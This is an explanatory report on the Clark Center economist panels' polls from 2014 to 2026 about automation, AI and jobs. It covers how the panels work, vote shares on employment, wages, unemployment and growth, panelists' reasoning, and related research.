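# What the Clark Center's economist panels have said about AI, robots and jobs, 2014 to 2026

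## How the panels work, and the 2014 poll on automation and wages

The Clark Center Forum is a polling project at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. It sends prominent academic economists short statements about economic policy, asks whether they agree, and publishes every answer under the economist's name. Most statements concern matters like taxes, trade or interest rates, but since 2014 several have dealt with automation, robots and artificial intelligence. The answers record what the economists thought at the time about how machines were affecting, or would affect, jobs and pay.

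The project began inside Booth's Initiative on Global Markets, and its older polls, including those of 2014 and 2017, appeared under the name IGM Forum. According to Chicago Booth's *Sam Kwei, ’14, on the Importance of Scholarship*, the Initiative became the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets through a gift made after Clark's death. Clark was a Booth graduate who spent his career at Goldman Sachs. The same page lists Booth professors Eric Budish and Anil Kashyap as codirectors. According to the Chicago Maroon, Kashyap had earlier directed the panel with Brian Barry. He also votes on it.

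The first panel, in the US, began weekly polls in late September 2011 (Gordon and Dahl, *Views among Economists*, 2013) and got a public website that November (ThinkAdvisor, *Economic think tank polls experts on key policy questions*, 2011). A European panel started in December 2016, with 50 economists from 27 universities and business schools by Chicago Booth's count. The Clark Center now runs a third panel, on finance.

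### Choosing the panelists and wording the statements

The organizers pick the panelists. On its website at the time of the 2014 poll, the Initiative on Global Markets (2014) said it wanted distinguished economists from all the major fields, old and young, from different regions and from both political parties and neither. All had to be senior faculty at "the most elite research universities in the United States." In practice that meant seven departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The panel had 41 members at first and later added ten more, including Abhijit Banerjee, Oliver Hart, Hilary Hoynes and Robert Shimer, whose votes appear below.

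Panelists and members of the public can suggest topics, but Booth faculty decide on the final wording. They usually send the panel a draft first and get back a handful of suggested clarifications. Panelists then answer by email, in their own time, and may look up whatever they like.

Each panelist chooses strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or no opinion. The Initiative meant "uncertain" for economists who know the subject but find the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" for those who feel unqualified to judge. Panelists can add a comment, and they rate their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10. This rating is not a probability, so agreeing with a confidence of 8 doesn't mean giving the statement an 80% chance of being true. A panelist can also vote "uncertain" with high confidence if they are quite sure that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

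Since September 2022, the Forum's statements have used only two words for the size of an effect, both defined in the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. A "substantial" effect is large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved." A "measurable" effect has a clear direction, though experts might differ on whether it is substantial. So an economist can agree that AI will have a measurable effect on something while thinking the effect rather small. Older polls used whatever adverb seemed to fit, such as "noticeably" or "significantly," without defining it. The 2014 statement on wages depended on the word "central," which caused a different problem.

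### The vote of February 25, 2014

The first automation poll came just after Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published *The Second Machine Age*, which argued that coming uses of automation would disrupt the economy and might hurt average workers. The poll, now titled *Robots* by the Clark Center, put two statements to the US panel. Statement A read: "Advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States." Statement B was that information technology and automation were "a central reason" why US median wages had stagnated over the previous decade even as productivity rose.

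Both statements are about the past, so a vote on either doesn't commit an economist to a forecast. An economist could have agreed with A in 2014 and still expected the next generation of machines to put millions out of work permanently. Readers of the news could easily miss this. The Washington Examiner's report, *Economists*, opened with "Robots aren't coming for our jobs," a prediction the panel had not made.

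The Forum publishes the full list of votes and confidence scores, so anyone can see where a headline number comes from. The shares below are calculated from that list, which covers 45 economists.

| | Votes | Raw share (all 45 listed) | Share of voters, each counted once | Confidence-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agree or strongly agree | 34 | 75.6% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| A: uncertain | 3 | 6.7% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
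| A: disagree | 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| A: no opinion or no answer | 7 | 15.6% | – | – |
| B: agree | 15 | 33.3% | 40.5% | 42.5% |
| B: uncertain | 13 | 28.9% | 35.1% | 29.5% |
| B: disagree or strongly disagree | 9 | 20.0% | 24.3% | 28.0% |
| B: no opinion or no answer | 8 | 17.8% | – | – |

The raw share is a percentage of everyone on the panel list, including three people who never replied. The confidence-weighted share excludes them and anyone who answered "no opinion," then weights each remaining vote by the panelist's confidence score. On statement A, the 38 voters' confidence scores totaled 257, and those who agreed accounted for 227, or 88%. Hoynes, the only panelist to disagree, gave a confidence of 9, so that vote counted nine times as much as that of Darrell Duffie of Stanford, who agreed with a confidence of 1.

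"76% of economists agreed" and "88% agreed" are both fair descriptions of the same poll. They differ mostly because of the seven economists who did not vote. Leaving them out raises agreement on A from 76% to 89%, and the weighting then lowers it by about a point. The weighting has a larger effect on B, though not one that is obvious from the "agree" row. It shrinks the uncertain group from 35% to under 30% and enlarges the group that disagreed, because the uncertain economists had given themselves lower scores. Any comparison with a later poll needs to use the same kind of share for both. The Washington Examiner used the raw shares, "more than three-quarters" and "one-third," but told its readers that robots are "probably" lowering wages, based on that one-third.

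### Why most panelists thought automation had not cut employment

Most of the economists who commented on statement A described machines destroying particular jobs and the people who held them finding others. David Autor of MIT strongly agreed with the statement and wrote, "Temporarily yes. Over the long run, no." Hart, of Harvard, wrote that "displaced workers have found jobs elsewhere, as theory might predict." Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton pointed to new openings in services. Nancy Stokey of Chicago, who answered with the maximum confidence of 10, argued that if automation had been reducing employment for two centuries, "almost no one would be working anymore."

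Stokey's argument works well against a large and steady loss of jobs. It is weaker against a modest loss, or against the possibility that employment grew but would have grown faster without the machines. Banerjee, of MIT, had this second kind of doubt. He voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 8 and wrote that it was hard to find evidence either way on whether automation had lowered the economy's total demand for labor. Nobody has observed how many jobs America would have had without automation, and the rise in jobs doesn't settle the question because the population was rising too. Hoynes, the only panelist to dissent outright, left no comment, so the reasons for that vote are unknown.

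A few panelists who agreed were uneasy about the word "employment." William Nordhaus of Yale would have preferred "unemployment," because people who grow richer may choose to work less, and a fall in employment for that reason is no cause for alarm. Kenneth Judd of Stanford made much the same point. Autor cited a different statistic to support his vote, the long rise in labor force participation over most of the 20th century.

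These measures can move quite differently after the same event. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 work, 3 are looking for work, and 37 are retired, studying, at home with children or otherwise not looking. The unemployment rate excludes those 37, so it is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%. Labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking, is 63%. Now suppose 5 of the 60 workers lose their jobs to a machine. If all 5 look for new work, the unemployment rate rises to 8 out of 63, or 12.7%, and participation stays at 63%. If all 5 give up looking, the unemployment rate rises only to 3 out of 58, or 5.2%, and participation falls to 58%.

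In both cases employment has fallen from 60 to 55, so both would count as evidence against statement A. A question about the unemployment rate would capture the change in the first case but very little of it in the second. Whether a poll asks about employment or unemployment therefore matters a good deal when comparing this poll with later ones, starting with the 2017 poll, which asked about long-term unemployment.

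### Why they split over wages

Fourteen of the 15 economists who blamed technology for flat wages also agreed that automation had not reduced employment. These views are compatible, because a worker who loses a factory job and finds a worse-paid one in a warehouse leaves total employment unchanged but pulls wages down. Hart said in one comment that displaced workers found other jobs, and in another that the loss of unskilled work "may well be a factor" in stagnant median income.

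Most of those who doubted statement B named other causes. Banerjee and Brunnermeier pointed to trade and globalization. Janet Currie of Princeton thought rising health care costs might matter more for the median worker, presumably because employers who pay more for insurance have less left for wages. Michael Greenstone, then at MIT, voted "uncertain" and blamed stagnant education levels and the financial crisis. Steven Kaplan of Chicago, also uncertain, said that information technology had helped the "top 1%" but that he could not tell how much it had affected the median worker compared with the crisis and government policy.

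But some of those who agreed named the same causes. Autor thought technology and trade were probably the two largest, and would have added the decline of unions. Shimer, who also agreed, thought trade was likely important too. Autor and Banerjee voted on opposite sides although both believed that trade had mattered, so much of the disagreement must be about how big one cause among several has to be before it is "central." Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley objected on this point, writing that technology and automation were "A reason, among others," and Ray Fair of Yale declined to vote because the question was too broad.

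The evidence was also in dispute. The Washington Examiner discussed the poll alongside *Don't Blame the Robots*, a study from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute. *Don't Blame the Robots* found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, whether median wages were rising or falling. If that is right, the loss of middle-wage jobs that Autor and others stressed cannot by itself explain wage stagnation that came much later, though technology could still have held wages down in some other way. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford doubted that anyone could settle the question, because so many things in an economy adjust at once.

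### How far to trust a panel like this

The best argument for the Forum is that a standing panel whose members sign their answers is much harder to cherry-pick than individual economists. The economist Justin Wolfers, writing for Freakonomics, complained that newspapers and television can always find some economist to defend any position, so the public never learns how much the profession agrees on. The panel also leaves a record that people can go back to years later.

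Gordon and Dahl, two economists at the University of California, San Diego, measured how much the panelists agreed on the first 80 questions. They counted an answer as opposing the consensus if it disagreed where the consensus was to agree, or the reverse. Only 6% of answers did so, and 32 of the questions had none. This measure is lenient because it never counts "uncertain" answers as opposition. On one question about the Federal Reserve, 54% disagreed and 41% were uncertain, and no answers were counted as opposing the consensus. When Gordon and Dahl instead counted every answer that differed from the most common one, the figure was 30%. They also found that opposition and uncertainty were both much lower on topics economists had already written a great deal about.

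The same measure can be applied to the 2014 poll by counting the 42 panelists who sent in any answer and treating "no opinion" as "uncertain," as Gordon and Dahl did. On statement A, one panelist (2%) disagreed with the majority. On statement B, nine (21%) did, more than three times the panel's usual rate, and another 43% were uncertain, compared with a norm of about 25%. Statement A was therefore one of the panel's settled questions, but statement B was contested, and a newspaper could not responsibly report it as what economists believe.

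Researchers disagree about whether the panel's disagreements are political. Gordon and Dahl looked for opposing clusters of panelists and found none. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalyzed the panel's answers, looking for a single line along which answers to many questions shift together. They found one, running from economists who favor free markets to those who favor government intervention, and a panelist's place on it was associated with department and party ties. It explained only 10 to 12% of the variation in answers, but none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced one as strong. People spread out along a line do not form clusters, so the earlier search could have missed this pattern. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, found the same kind of alignment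 in a representative survey of economists. This is probably a minor concern for the automation poll, because the statements that the 2016 paper lists as most closely tied to ideology cover topics such as the minimum wage, bailouts and fiscal stimulus, and none is about automation.

The larger problem is whether the panelists represent the profession. The Initiative defended its method by saying that some 40 opinions can stand for a wider population "if the sample is representative of that population," but a hand-picked group from seven departments does not obviously meet that condition. Sievertsen and Smith (2022), in *Male and female voices in economics*, found that 53 US panelists had earned their doctorates at 13 universities, 76% of them at just four. The European panel was somewhat more varied. The blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that Gordon and Dahl present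 agreement among 41 selected people as agreement in the profession, and cites a survey in which only 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Outsiders also cannot verify the panel's political balance, because no public data exist on the panelists' politics, according to Kashyap, who is cited in *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*. Van Gunten and colleagues add that many of the Forum's statements are "softball" items with textbook answers, which makes the panel look more united than it would on harder ones.

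Sievertsen and Smith also ask the Forum to reconsider weighting answers by confidence. Men on the panels rate their confidence about half a point higher than women in comparable positions, which tilts the weighted results toward the men. Sarsons and Xu (2021), in *Confidence Men?*, trace the gap to questions outside a woman's own field, but Sievertsen and Smith also find it among specialists. The overall distortion is slight, since women supply 19% of the opinions and 18% after weighting. A bigger effect, visible in the 2014 vote on wages, is that weighting tends to make a panel look surer than its members are, because panelists who answer "uncertain" report an average confidence of 4.6, against 8.0 for those with strong views.

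Economists may also read a statement differently from the public. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 of the panel's questions, lightly reworded, to samples of about 1,000 American households. Zingales was a member of the panel and a director of the Initiative. On average the two groups' rates of agreement differed by 35 percentage points, and the gap tended to be wider where the economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought barely changed their answers. Sapienza and Zingales suspect that economists answer the literal question while the public answers the one it assumes is meant. About 92% of the panel agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public the figures were 46% and 43%, so people seem to have treated the two as one question.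 For this reason, Sapienza and Zingales warn against using the panel's votes as a policy tool.

Statement A can be misread in the same way. Read literally, it is about the total number of jobs, but someone whose plant has just closed may well take it to mean that automation does workers no harm. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed with the statement while writing that automation "can cause significant displacement and can require costly adjustments." Thirty-four economists endorsed the statement in its literal sense. The poll did not cover whether automation harms workers, how long a displaced worker takes to find a job, or what that job pays.

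The 2014 poll, like other Forum votes, recorded only whether panelists agreed with a statement and how confident they were, whereas surveys of machine learning researchers collect probabilities and dates. It would be a mistake to read the 76% of the panel who agreed with statement A as a 76% chance that automation had not reduced employment, let alone that AI will not.

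## The 2017 polls on long-term unemployment and compensation

In September 2017 the Forum sent the same two statements to its US and European panels. The date comes from *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017), the Economic Society of Australia's copy of the poll, which the Society ran a month later. Statement A read, "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed ..."

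Statement B was that the spread of the same technologies in these countries would probably bring benefits large enough that they could be used to compensate workers who are "substantially negatively affected" for their lost wages.

Neither statement repeats one from 2014, so the two polls can't show whether economists had become more worried.

Of the 42 economists on the US list of the Clark Center for Global Markets, 16 (38%) agreed with A, 12 (29%) were uncertain and 9 (21%) disagreed. Four did not reply and one had no opinion. Weighted by confidence, the shares are 43%, 31% and 26%, close to the 43%, 32% and 24% from counting each of the 37 voters once. The largest group expected a substantial rise in long-term unemployment, but was well short of a majority. By Gordon and Dahl's measure, 24% of those who replied opposed the most common answer, which makes A about as contested as the 2014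 statement on wages.

On question B, 33 of the 42 economists agreed (79%, or 89% when weighted). The count may be one too low, because David Autor added a note saying that he had misread the question and should have voted "strongly agree."

The Clark Center for Global Markets lists 50 economists on the European panel for this poll, 13 of whom did not answer. The panel was divided on A, with nearly a quarter uncertain, and a majority agreed with B, according to Chicago Booth Review's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* The median votes were "uncertain" on A and "agree" on B, according to one panelist's voting record, Clark Center for Global Markets' *Luis Garicano*. A median of "uncertain" means that there was no majority for or against A among those who voted in Europe either.

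### Whether displaced workers would find other jobs

William Nordhaus strongly disagreed with statement A for "at least the next 20 years." After that, Nordhaus wrote, it would depend on how AI evolved. Autor thought a large rise in long-term unemployment was possible but had so far seen no evidence that "this time is different." This argument relies on past experience, and it works as long as new machines affect jobs in roughly the way the old ones did. By setting a time limit, Nordhaus conceded that they might stop doing so.

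Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics, who also strongly disagreed, said that machines destroy jobs in some sectors while other sectors create them, and that such shifts "are common without large unemployment hikes." Autor and Salomons (2020), in *Is Automation Labor Share-Displacing?*, describe several ways this can happen. An industry that automates may sell more of its product, the industries that buy from it may expand, and activity may shift toward industries that still need many workers. In a speech on robots and AI, Pissarides said that Europe's challenge was whether people were ready to move into the available work, not whether there would be enough of it.

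Many of the economists on the other side had a similar worry. Angus Deaton of Princeton expected long-term unemployment to rise, "not because it must," but because governments would not adopt the policies needed to prevent it. Jonathan Levin of Stanford found it hard to forecast how quickly old jobs would disappear and new ones appear. Michael Greenstone thought the length of the adjustment mattered most, and Kenneth Judd expected people to use unemployment insurance to search longer in a market with fewer openings. None of them claimed that the economy would run out of jobs.

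Several panelists thought the rise would be temporary, but A's wording meant that two economists with that same forecast could easily have voted on opposite sides. Oliver Hart wrote that unemployment might go up at first, "but maybe not long-term." Jordi Galí, of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, agreed with A because it "Must be true in the short run" unless total spending in the economy was growing. In A, "for long periods" describes how long each worker is out of a job, not how long the rise in unemployment lasts. If factories automate over five years, and each worker they dismiss spends two years looking for a new job, long-term unemployment goes up even though the rise is temporary.

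Robert Shimer and Jan Eeckhout expected workers to be harmed in ways other than unemployment. Shimer wrote that, with institutions fixed, wages and participation would fall for some workers "but unemployment will not increase." Eeckhout expected low pay, unsatisfying work and perhaps a smaller labor force, none of which would raise the unemployment rate. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth made the same point about earlier technologies in a comment on a 2026 Clark Center poll. Someone quite pessimistic about how workers will fare could therefore vote against A, and the poll's totals don't separate such votes from Pissarides's.

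### Acemoglu and the industrial robots

In 2014 Daron Acemoglu of MIT agreed, with a confidence of 9, that automation had not historically reduced US employment. In 2017 Acemoglu voted "uncertain" on A. The votes are consistent because the first was about past employment and the second about future unemployment. But in 2017 Acemoglu also commented that recent research had found "negative employment effects from industrial robots," and that AI and more mature robots might have different effects.

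Some of that research was Acemoglu's own. In *Robots and Jobs*, a 2017 working paper, he and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University compared local labor markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Robots spread much faster in some industries than in others, with car making far ahead, so places that already specialized in those industries were more exposed. Because American carmakers might have been cutting jobs for other reasons, they used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the part of the US increase in robots that came from advances in the technology.

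They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. Their published 2020 version has estimates of 0.2 points and 0.42%. American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so these figures also approximate the total effect. In a country with 200 million adults, 0.2 points is 400,000 people, which is enough to hurt particular towns but would be hard to spot in national statistics.

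The estimates don't show whether statement A is true, because they count lost jobs without separating workers who kept looking for work from those who gave up. They also come from comparing places, which shows how much worse the exposed areas did than the others. Turning that into a national figure requires assumptions about how much work cheaper goods created elsewhere.

The Economic Policy Institute (2017) complained that the media had presented the study as evidence of a "robot apocalypse." It accepted that automation had displaced workers in particular occupations, but saw "no basis for claiming" that it had raised or would raise overall joblessness. The complaint is fair because the estimates are small. But "no basis" goes too far, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the national effect on employment was negative.

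Research on other countries has produced different results. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), studied 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), examined local labor markets in Germany between 1994 and 2014 and found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation, and the loss fell on young people who would otherwise have started in manufacturing. If similar machines reduced employment in America but not in Germany, the difference may be partly due to how each country trains and protects its workers, which panelists were asked to hold fixed in Question A.

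### Whether the condition loaded the question

Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth didn't understand the premise: "We create tools but no one learns how to use them?" Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin wrote that suppressing the response of labor markets and training "loads the question in direction of unemployment."

The Forum has a decent reason to set such a condition, as it does in other polls, for instance on corporate taxes. The condition lets panelists judge one change at a time without having to guess what governments will do next. With training, though, it isn't obvious what stays fixed. If A means that governments add no new retraining programs, it is a sensible question about technology under current policy. If it means that nobody learns new skills, it rules out one of the main ways displaced workers have found jobs in the past. Potts (2017), in *Robots, Artificial Intelligence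 and the 'Future of Work'*, makes this last criticism and adds that phrases like "for long periods" turned the poll into "somewhat of a Rorschach test."

The comments suggest that the condition made some economists more inclined to agree. Larry Samuelson wrote that appropriate institutions and retraining could significantly reduce the effect on unemployment. But the condition's influence can't have been very large, since fewer than half of the US voters agreed even with it in place. It made Shimer less inclined to agree, because he thought that fixed institutions would lead to lower wages and participation.

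The Forum hasn't put the same statement to the same people without the condition, which would be a cleaner test. In its May 2026 poll, which had no such condition, fewer than 10% agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment rates, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). But that statement also had a ten-year horizon, left out robots and covered all unemployment, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the missing condition. Honohan was probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown.

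### Gains that could compensate, and whether they would

B describes what economists call potential compensation, or the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. If a new machine brings its owners and customers $10 million a year and costs displaced workers $3 million in wages, it passes even if the workers receive nothing. Most economists who agreed with B were not predicting that anyone would compensate the losers.

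Sixteen US panelists commented on B, and eleven raised the question of whether the compensation would happen. Autor thought the losers "almost surely won't be compensated." Anil Kashyap pointed to trade adjustment assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, as a reason for skepticism. Several Europeans were also skeptical. Kevin O'Rourke of Oxford wrote only "Kaldor-Hicks: seriously?", and Peter Neary, also of Oxford, wrote that proper compensation would take "Nordic levels of income support and retraining."

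Others doubted that money would be enough. B mentions only lost wages, but Abhijit Banerjee wrote, "Having a job matters even if it does not change earnings," and Hart worried about the self-esteem of people who lose a good job. Shimer warned that compensating displaced workers would reduce their employment further, presumably because the payments would make finding work less urgent.

Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth, one of the many panelists who thought the gains would be large enough, reasoned that firms generally invest in technology only when it is profitable, so the gains should exceed the losses. Per Krusell of Stockholm University argued similarly. Martin Hellwig of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods hinted at a gap in this argument when he wrote that the answer depends on frictions in the labor market.

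Suppose a machine costs $49,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns $50,000, and the best other job this worker can find pays $35,000. The firm gains $1,000 and the worker loses $15,000. Cases like this arise when people earn much more in their current job than they could elsewhere. They show that a firm's profit from a machine doesn't prove that the gains could cover the losses, but they don't refute B, which is about the total gains from robots and AI.

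In later Forum polls, economists voted on whether autonomous cars would raise "average welfare" over the next decade at least as much as smartphones had over the previous one. Because the statement was about the average, it also left out who would gain and who would lose. The median European vote was "disagree," according to the Clark Center for Global Markets.

### The Australian replication

In October 2017 the Economic Society of Australia put both statements to its own panel, replacing "advanced countries" with "Australia," and published 33 replies. On A, 6 agreed (18%), 8 were uncertain (24%) and 19 disagreed (58%). On B, 24 agreed (73%).

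Borland's *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'* compares these results with the American ones. Its US figures for A, 38%, 29% and 21%, are raw shares of all 42 listed panelists. Its US figure for B, 88%, is well above the raw share of 79% and appears to be the weighted share. The Australian list includes only people who replied, so the fairest comparison is with the unweighted answers of the 38 Americans who replied.

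| | US: all 42 listed | US: the 38 who replied | US: confidence-weighted | Australia: the 33 who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agree | 38% | 42% | 43% | 18% |
| A: uncertain | 29% | 32% | 31% | 24% |
| A: disagree | 21% | 24% | 26% | 58% |
| B: agree | 79% | 87% | 89% | 73% |

The mix-up makes little difference. On B, the weighted figure happens to be close to the correct one. On A, the raw figures slightly understate American agreement, and the actual gap between the countries is 24 points rather than 20.

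Borland suggests that the gap arose because more of the Americans took the condition about institutions and training seriously, and because Australia had not recently been through anything like the Great Recession. The comments only partly support the first reason. Several Australians also took the condition seriously, including John Quiggin, who called it "The crucial factor" and agreed with A, although Saul Eslake said he did not read it "too narrowly."

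The difference in country may matter more. James Morley, who strongly disagreed, argued that displaced Australians mostly live in large, dynamic cities, not in the equivalent of the Midwestern rust belt. An economist could accept that and still expect displaced workers in Ohio to struggle. The Australian vote therefore suggests that economists can disagree even with the condition in place, but the Australian panel wasn't judging the US forecast.

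According to Borland, most of the Australians who disagreed with B seem to have doubted that compensation would be paid, which is a different objection from doubting that it could be. Paul Frijters took the question literally and strongly agreed, noting that the gains could also be used "to paint parliament pink."

### Long-term unemployment since 2017

In September 2017 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million people who had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, roughly a quarter of the unemployed. The number fell to 1.1 million by February 2020, then jumped to 4.2 million in March 2021, a year into the pandemic. It fell as the economy reopened, then rose to 1.9 million in August 2025, again about a quarter of the unemployed. In the European Union, where the official threshold is 12 months, long-term unemployment fell from more than 3% of the labor force in 2017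 to about 2% in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported that overall unemployment was close to a record low worldwide but was starting to rise in several countries, partly because of higher interest rates.

The increase that 16 American panelists thought likely had not appeared in these figures by 2025, although firms had installed many more robots and begun to use generative AI. This somewhat supports Nordhaus and Pissarides. It is weaker evidence against Shimer and Eeckhout, who had expected the damage not to appear in unemployment statistics.

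It doesn't prove the 16 wrong, because A has no deadline and they could say in any year that the rise was still to come. A also required institutions and training to stay fixed, but they changed during the pandemic, when governments extended unemployment benefits and paid firms to keep idle workers on their books. Even a clear rise would have been hard to judge, because someone would have had to separate the effect of machines from the effects of lockdowns and interest rates, then decide whether it was "substantial," a word the Forum did not define until 2022. Nordhaus's forecast is easier to check because its 20 years end in 2037.

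## The polls on AI since 2023: growth, unemployment and skilled workers' pay

From 2023 on, the Forum polled its panels about AI more often, and the statements no longer mentioned robots. Some of these polls, such as those on market power and the EU's AI Act, have little to do with work. In another, European economists judged whether AI would create "deep challenges for society," with labor markets as one of many examples. The polls on income growth, unemployment and skilled workers' pay bear more directly on jobs.

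### Income growth

In its *AI and Productivity Growth* poll, the Clark Center asked US economists whether ten years of using AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe "over the subsequent two decades." Barry Eichengreen's comment on the period, "Between 2033 and 2053?", places the poll in 2023. He agreed because economies had needed a similar time to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies. Of the 41 economists listed, 18 agreed, 19 were uncertain, 3 did not answer and only William Nordhaus disagreed. In the European version, 17 of 50 agreed, 21 were uncertain, 11 did not answer and one, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, strongly disagreed.

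Bloom argued that growth had been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years was "far too fast for any big invention to change GDP." The second point seems to answer a different question, since the statement was about growth in the twenty years after a decade of AI use. Eric Maskin of Harvard, who may have made the same mistake, expected a very substantial increase in growth eventually but voted "uncertain" because it might take longer than ten years. The dates don't affect Bloom's point about the slowdown, and Richard Thaler raised a similar doubt, asking why AI should do what the internet and the smartphone had not.

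The statement also didn't specify a baseline for the increase. John Vickers of Oxford assumed a comparison with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout was certain that growth would be faster than in such a world, but not that it would be faster than in past decades. For example, if growth would have fallen from 1.5% to 1% a year as populations aged, but AI brings it back to 1.5%, an economist using Vickers's baseline can agree with the statement, while one comparing growth with the past would see no increase.

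The Forum polled its economists on growth again in late 2025. The Clark Center's column on the votes, *AI and Growth*, mentions that year's long government shutdown and refers to 1995 as "thirty years ago." This time the statement covered growth over the next ten years but not the two decades after that.

| Weighted by confidence | Period of faster growth | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
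| US, 2023 | About 2033 to 2053 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe, 2023 | About 2033 to 2053 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| US, late 2025 | About 2025 to 2035 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, late 2025 | About 2025 to 2035 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The shares barely changed, although the 2025 statement allowed much less time for the gains to arrive. An economist who thought in both years that they would take two decades should have agreed in 2023 and disagreed in 2025. Some economists may therefore have come to expect the gains sooner. Changes in the panel may also have affected the shares, since ten of the 45 economists on the late 2025 US list were not on the 2023 list, and six people had left.

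In 2023 Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute was uncertain, with a confidence of 7, because apparent breakthroughs don't always raise measured productivity. In late 2025 he agreed, and put the chance that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth at more than 50%. If incomes would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, an extra half point would make them about 5% higher after ten years than they would have been. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD also expected faster growth, "but by an amount which is not that large." The two may well have expected similar growth but disagreed about whether to call it "substantial."

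Daron Acemoglu, who had been uncertain in 2023, was among the few who disagreed in 2025. In a comment on the US poll, he wrote that large gains require applications that raise productivity, that these "aren't around yet," and that complex organizations would then need time to adopt them. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth expected substantial gains but thought early statistics would probably understate them. A firm that adopts a new technology spends many hours retraining people and reorganizing their work. Statisticians count those hours but miss much of the resulting know-how, so they underestimate productivity at first and overestimate it later.

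Both economists expected a delay but disagreed about how much growth would occur within ten years. A drawback of Syverson's argument is that weak productivity figures in the first few years couldn't refute it. Acemoglu's claim about missing applications has held up less well than the point about slow organizations. By May 2026, Acemoglu was describing the evidence on skilled workers as scant except in coding.

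### The European panel on unemployment

In late 2025 the European panel also voted on whether AI would substantially raise unemployment rates in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. In their comments on the poll, economists who had been fairly confident about growth were much less confident about jobs. Blanchard, who had offered a probability when discussing productivity, wrote only that "we really do not know, and history is not necessarily a guide this time."

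Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics did think history was a guide. Reis expected AI to add 0.6 to 1.3 points to productivity growth, but saw little evidence, in theory or in data, that faster productivity growth raises unemployment, or that automation does so in the long run. Patrick Honohan expected unemployment to rise within the ten years the statement covered, as workers moved between jobs, and Christian Leuz thought it could rise during the transition. Reis and Honohan could both be right, since unemployment could rise within ten years without staying higher in the long run.

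Elias Papaioannou of London Business School wasn't sure about unemployment but "firmly" expected labor force participation to fall. Pol Antràs of Harvard couldn't tell whether AI would bring more job changes, more unemployment or lower participation. The statement covered only unemployment, but both economists saw other ways AI might harm the labor market, and Papaioannou probably thought lower participation was the more likely one.

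### The US poll of May 2026

The US panel's May 2026 votes on unemployment are the most recent ones listed on AI and jobs. As of late November, the Clark Center's US list had no newer poll on AI. As of October, the only recent poll touching on AI on its *European Economic Experts Panel* page was about Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud computing and AI.

The first statement was that ten years of AI use "will lead to a substantial increase" in advanced countries' unemployment rates. Weighted by confidence, 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain, according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026). The panel was less uncertain about the other two statements. Fifty-one percent agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, while 36% were uncertain and 13% disagreed. Sixty-nine percent agreed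 that AI would make the returns to investment in education substantially more uncertain.

Fifteen economists commented on the unemployment statement on the Clark Center's poll page, and six pointed to harm that an unemployment rate would miss or understate. Erik Hurst wrote that technologies that displace labor have historically lowered labor force participation instead of raising unemployment. James Stock of Harvard thought workers with obsolete skills were more likely to drop out of the formal labor market, "but who knows..." Hilary Hoynes was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. Kenneth Judd expected substantial wage losses and early retirements, and Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought there could be a lot of underemployment.

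José Scheinkman of Columbia explained why the same technology might produce unemployment in one country and lower pay in another. Suppose AI reduces what employers are willing to pay for translators. Translators will earn less where wages can fall, and more of them will lose their jobs where contracts or minimum wages prevent that. Scheinkman therefore expected more unemployment in countries with rigid wages, and stagnant or falling wages in other countries. The poll's statement covered all advanced countries together, so no vote clearly matched his fairly definite forecast.

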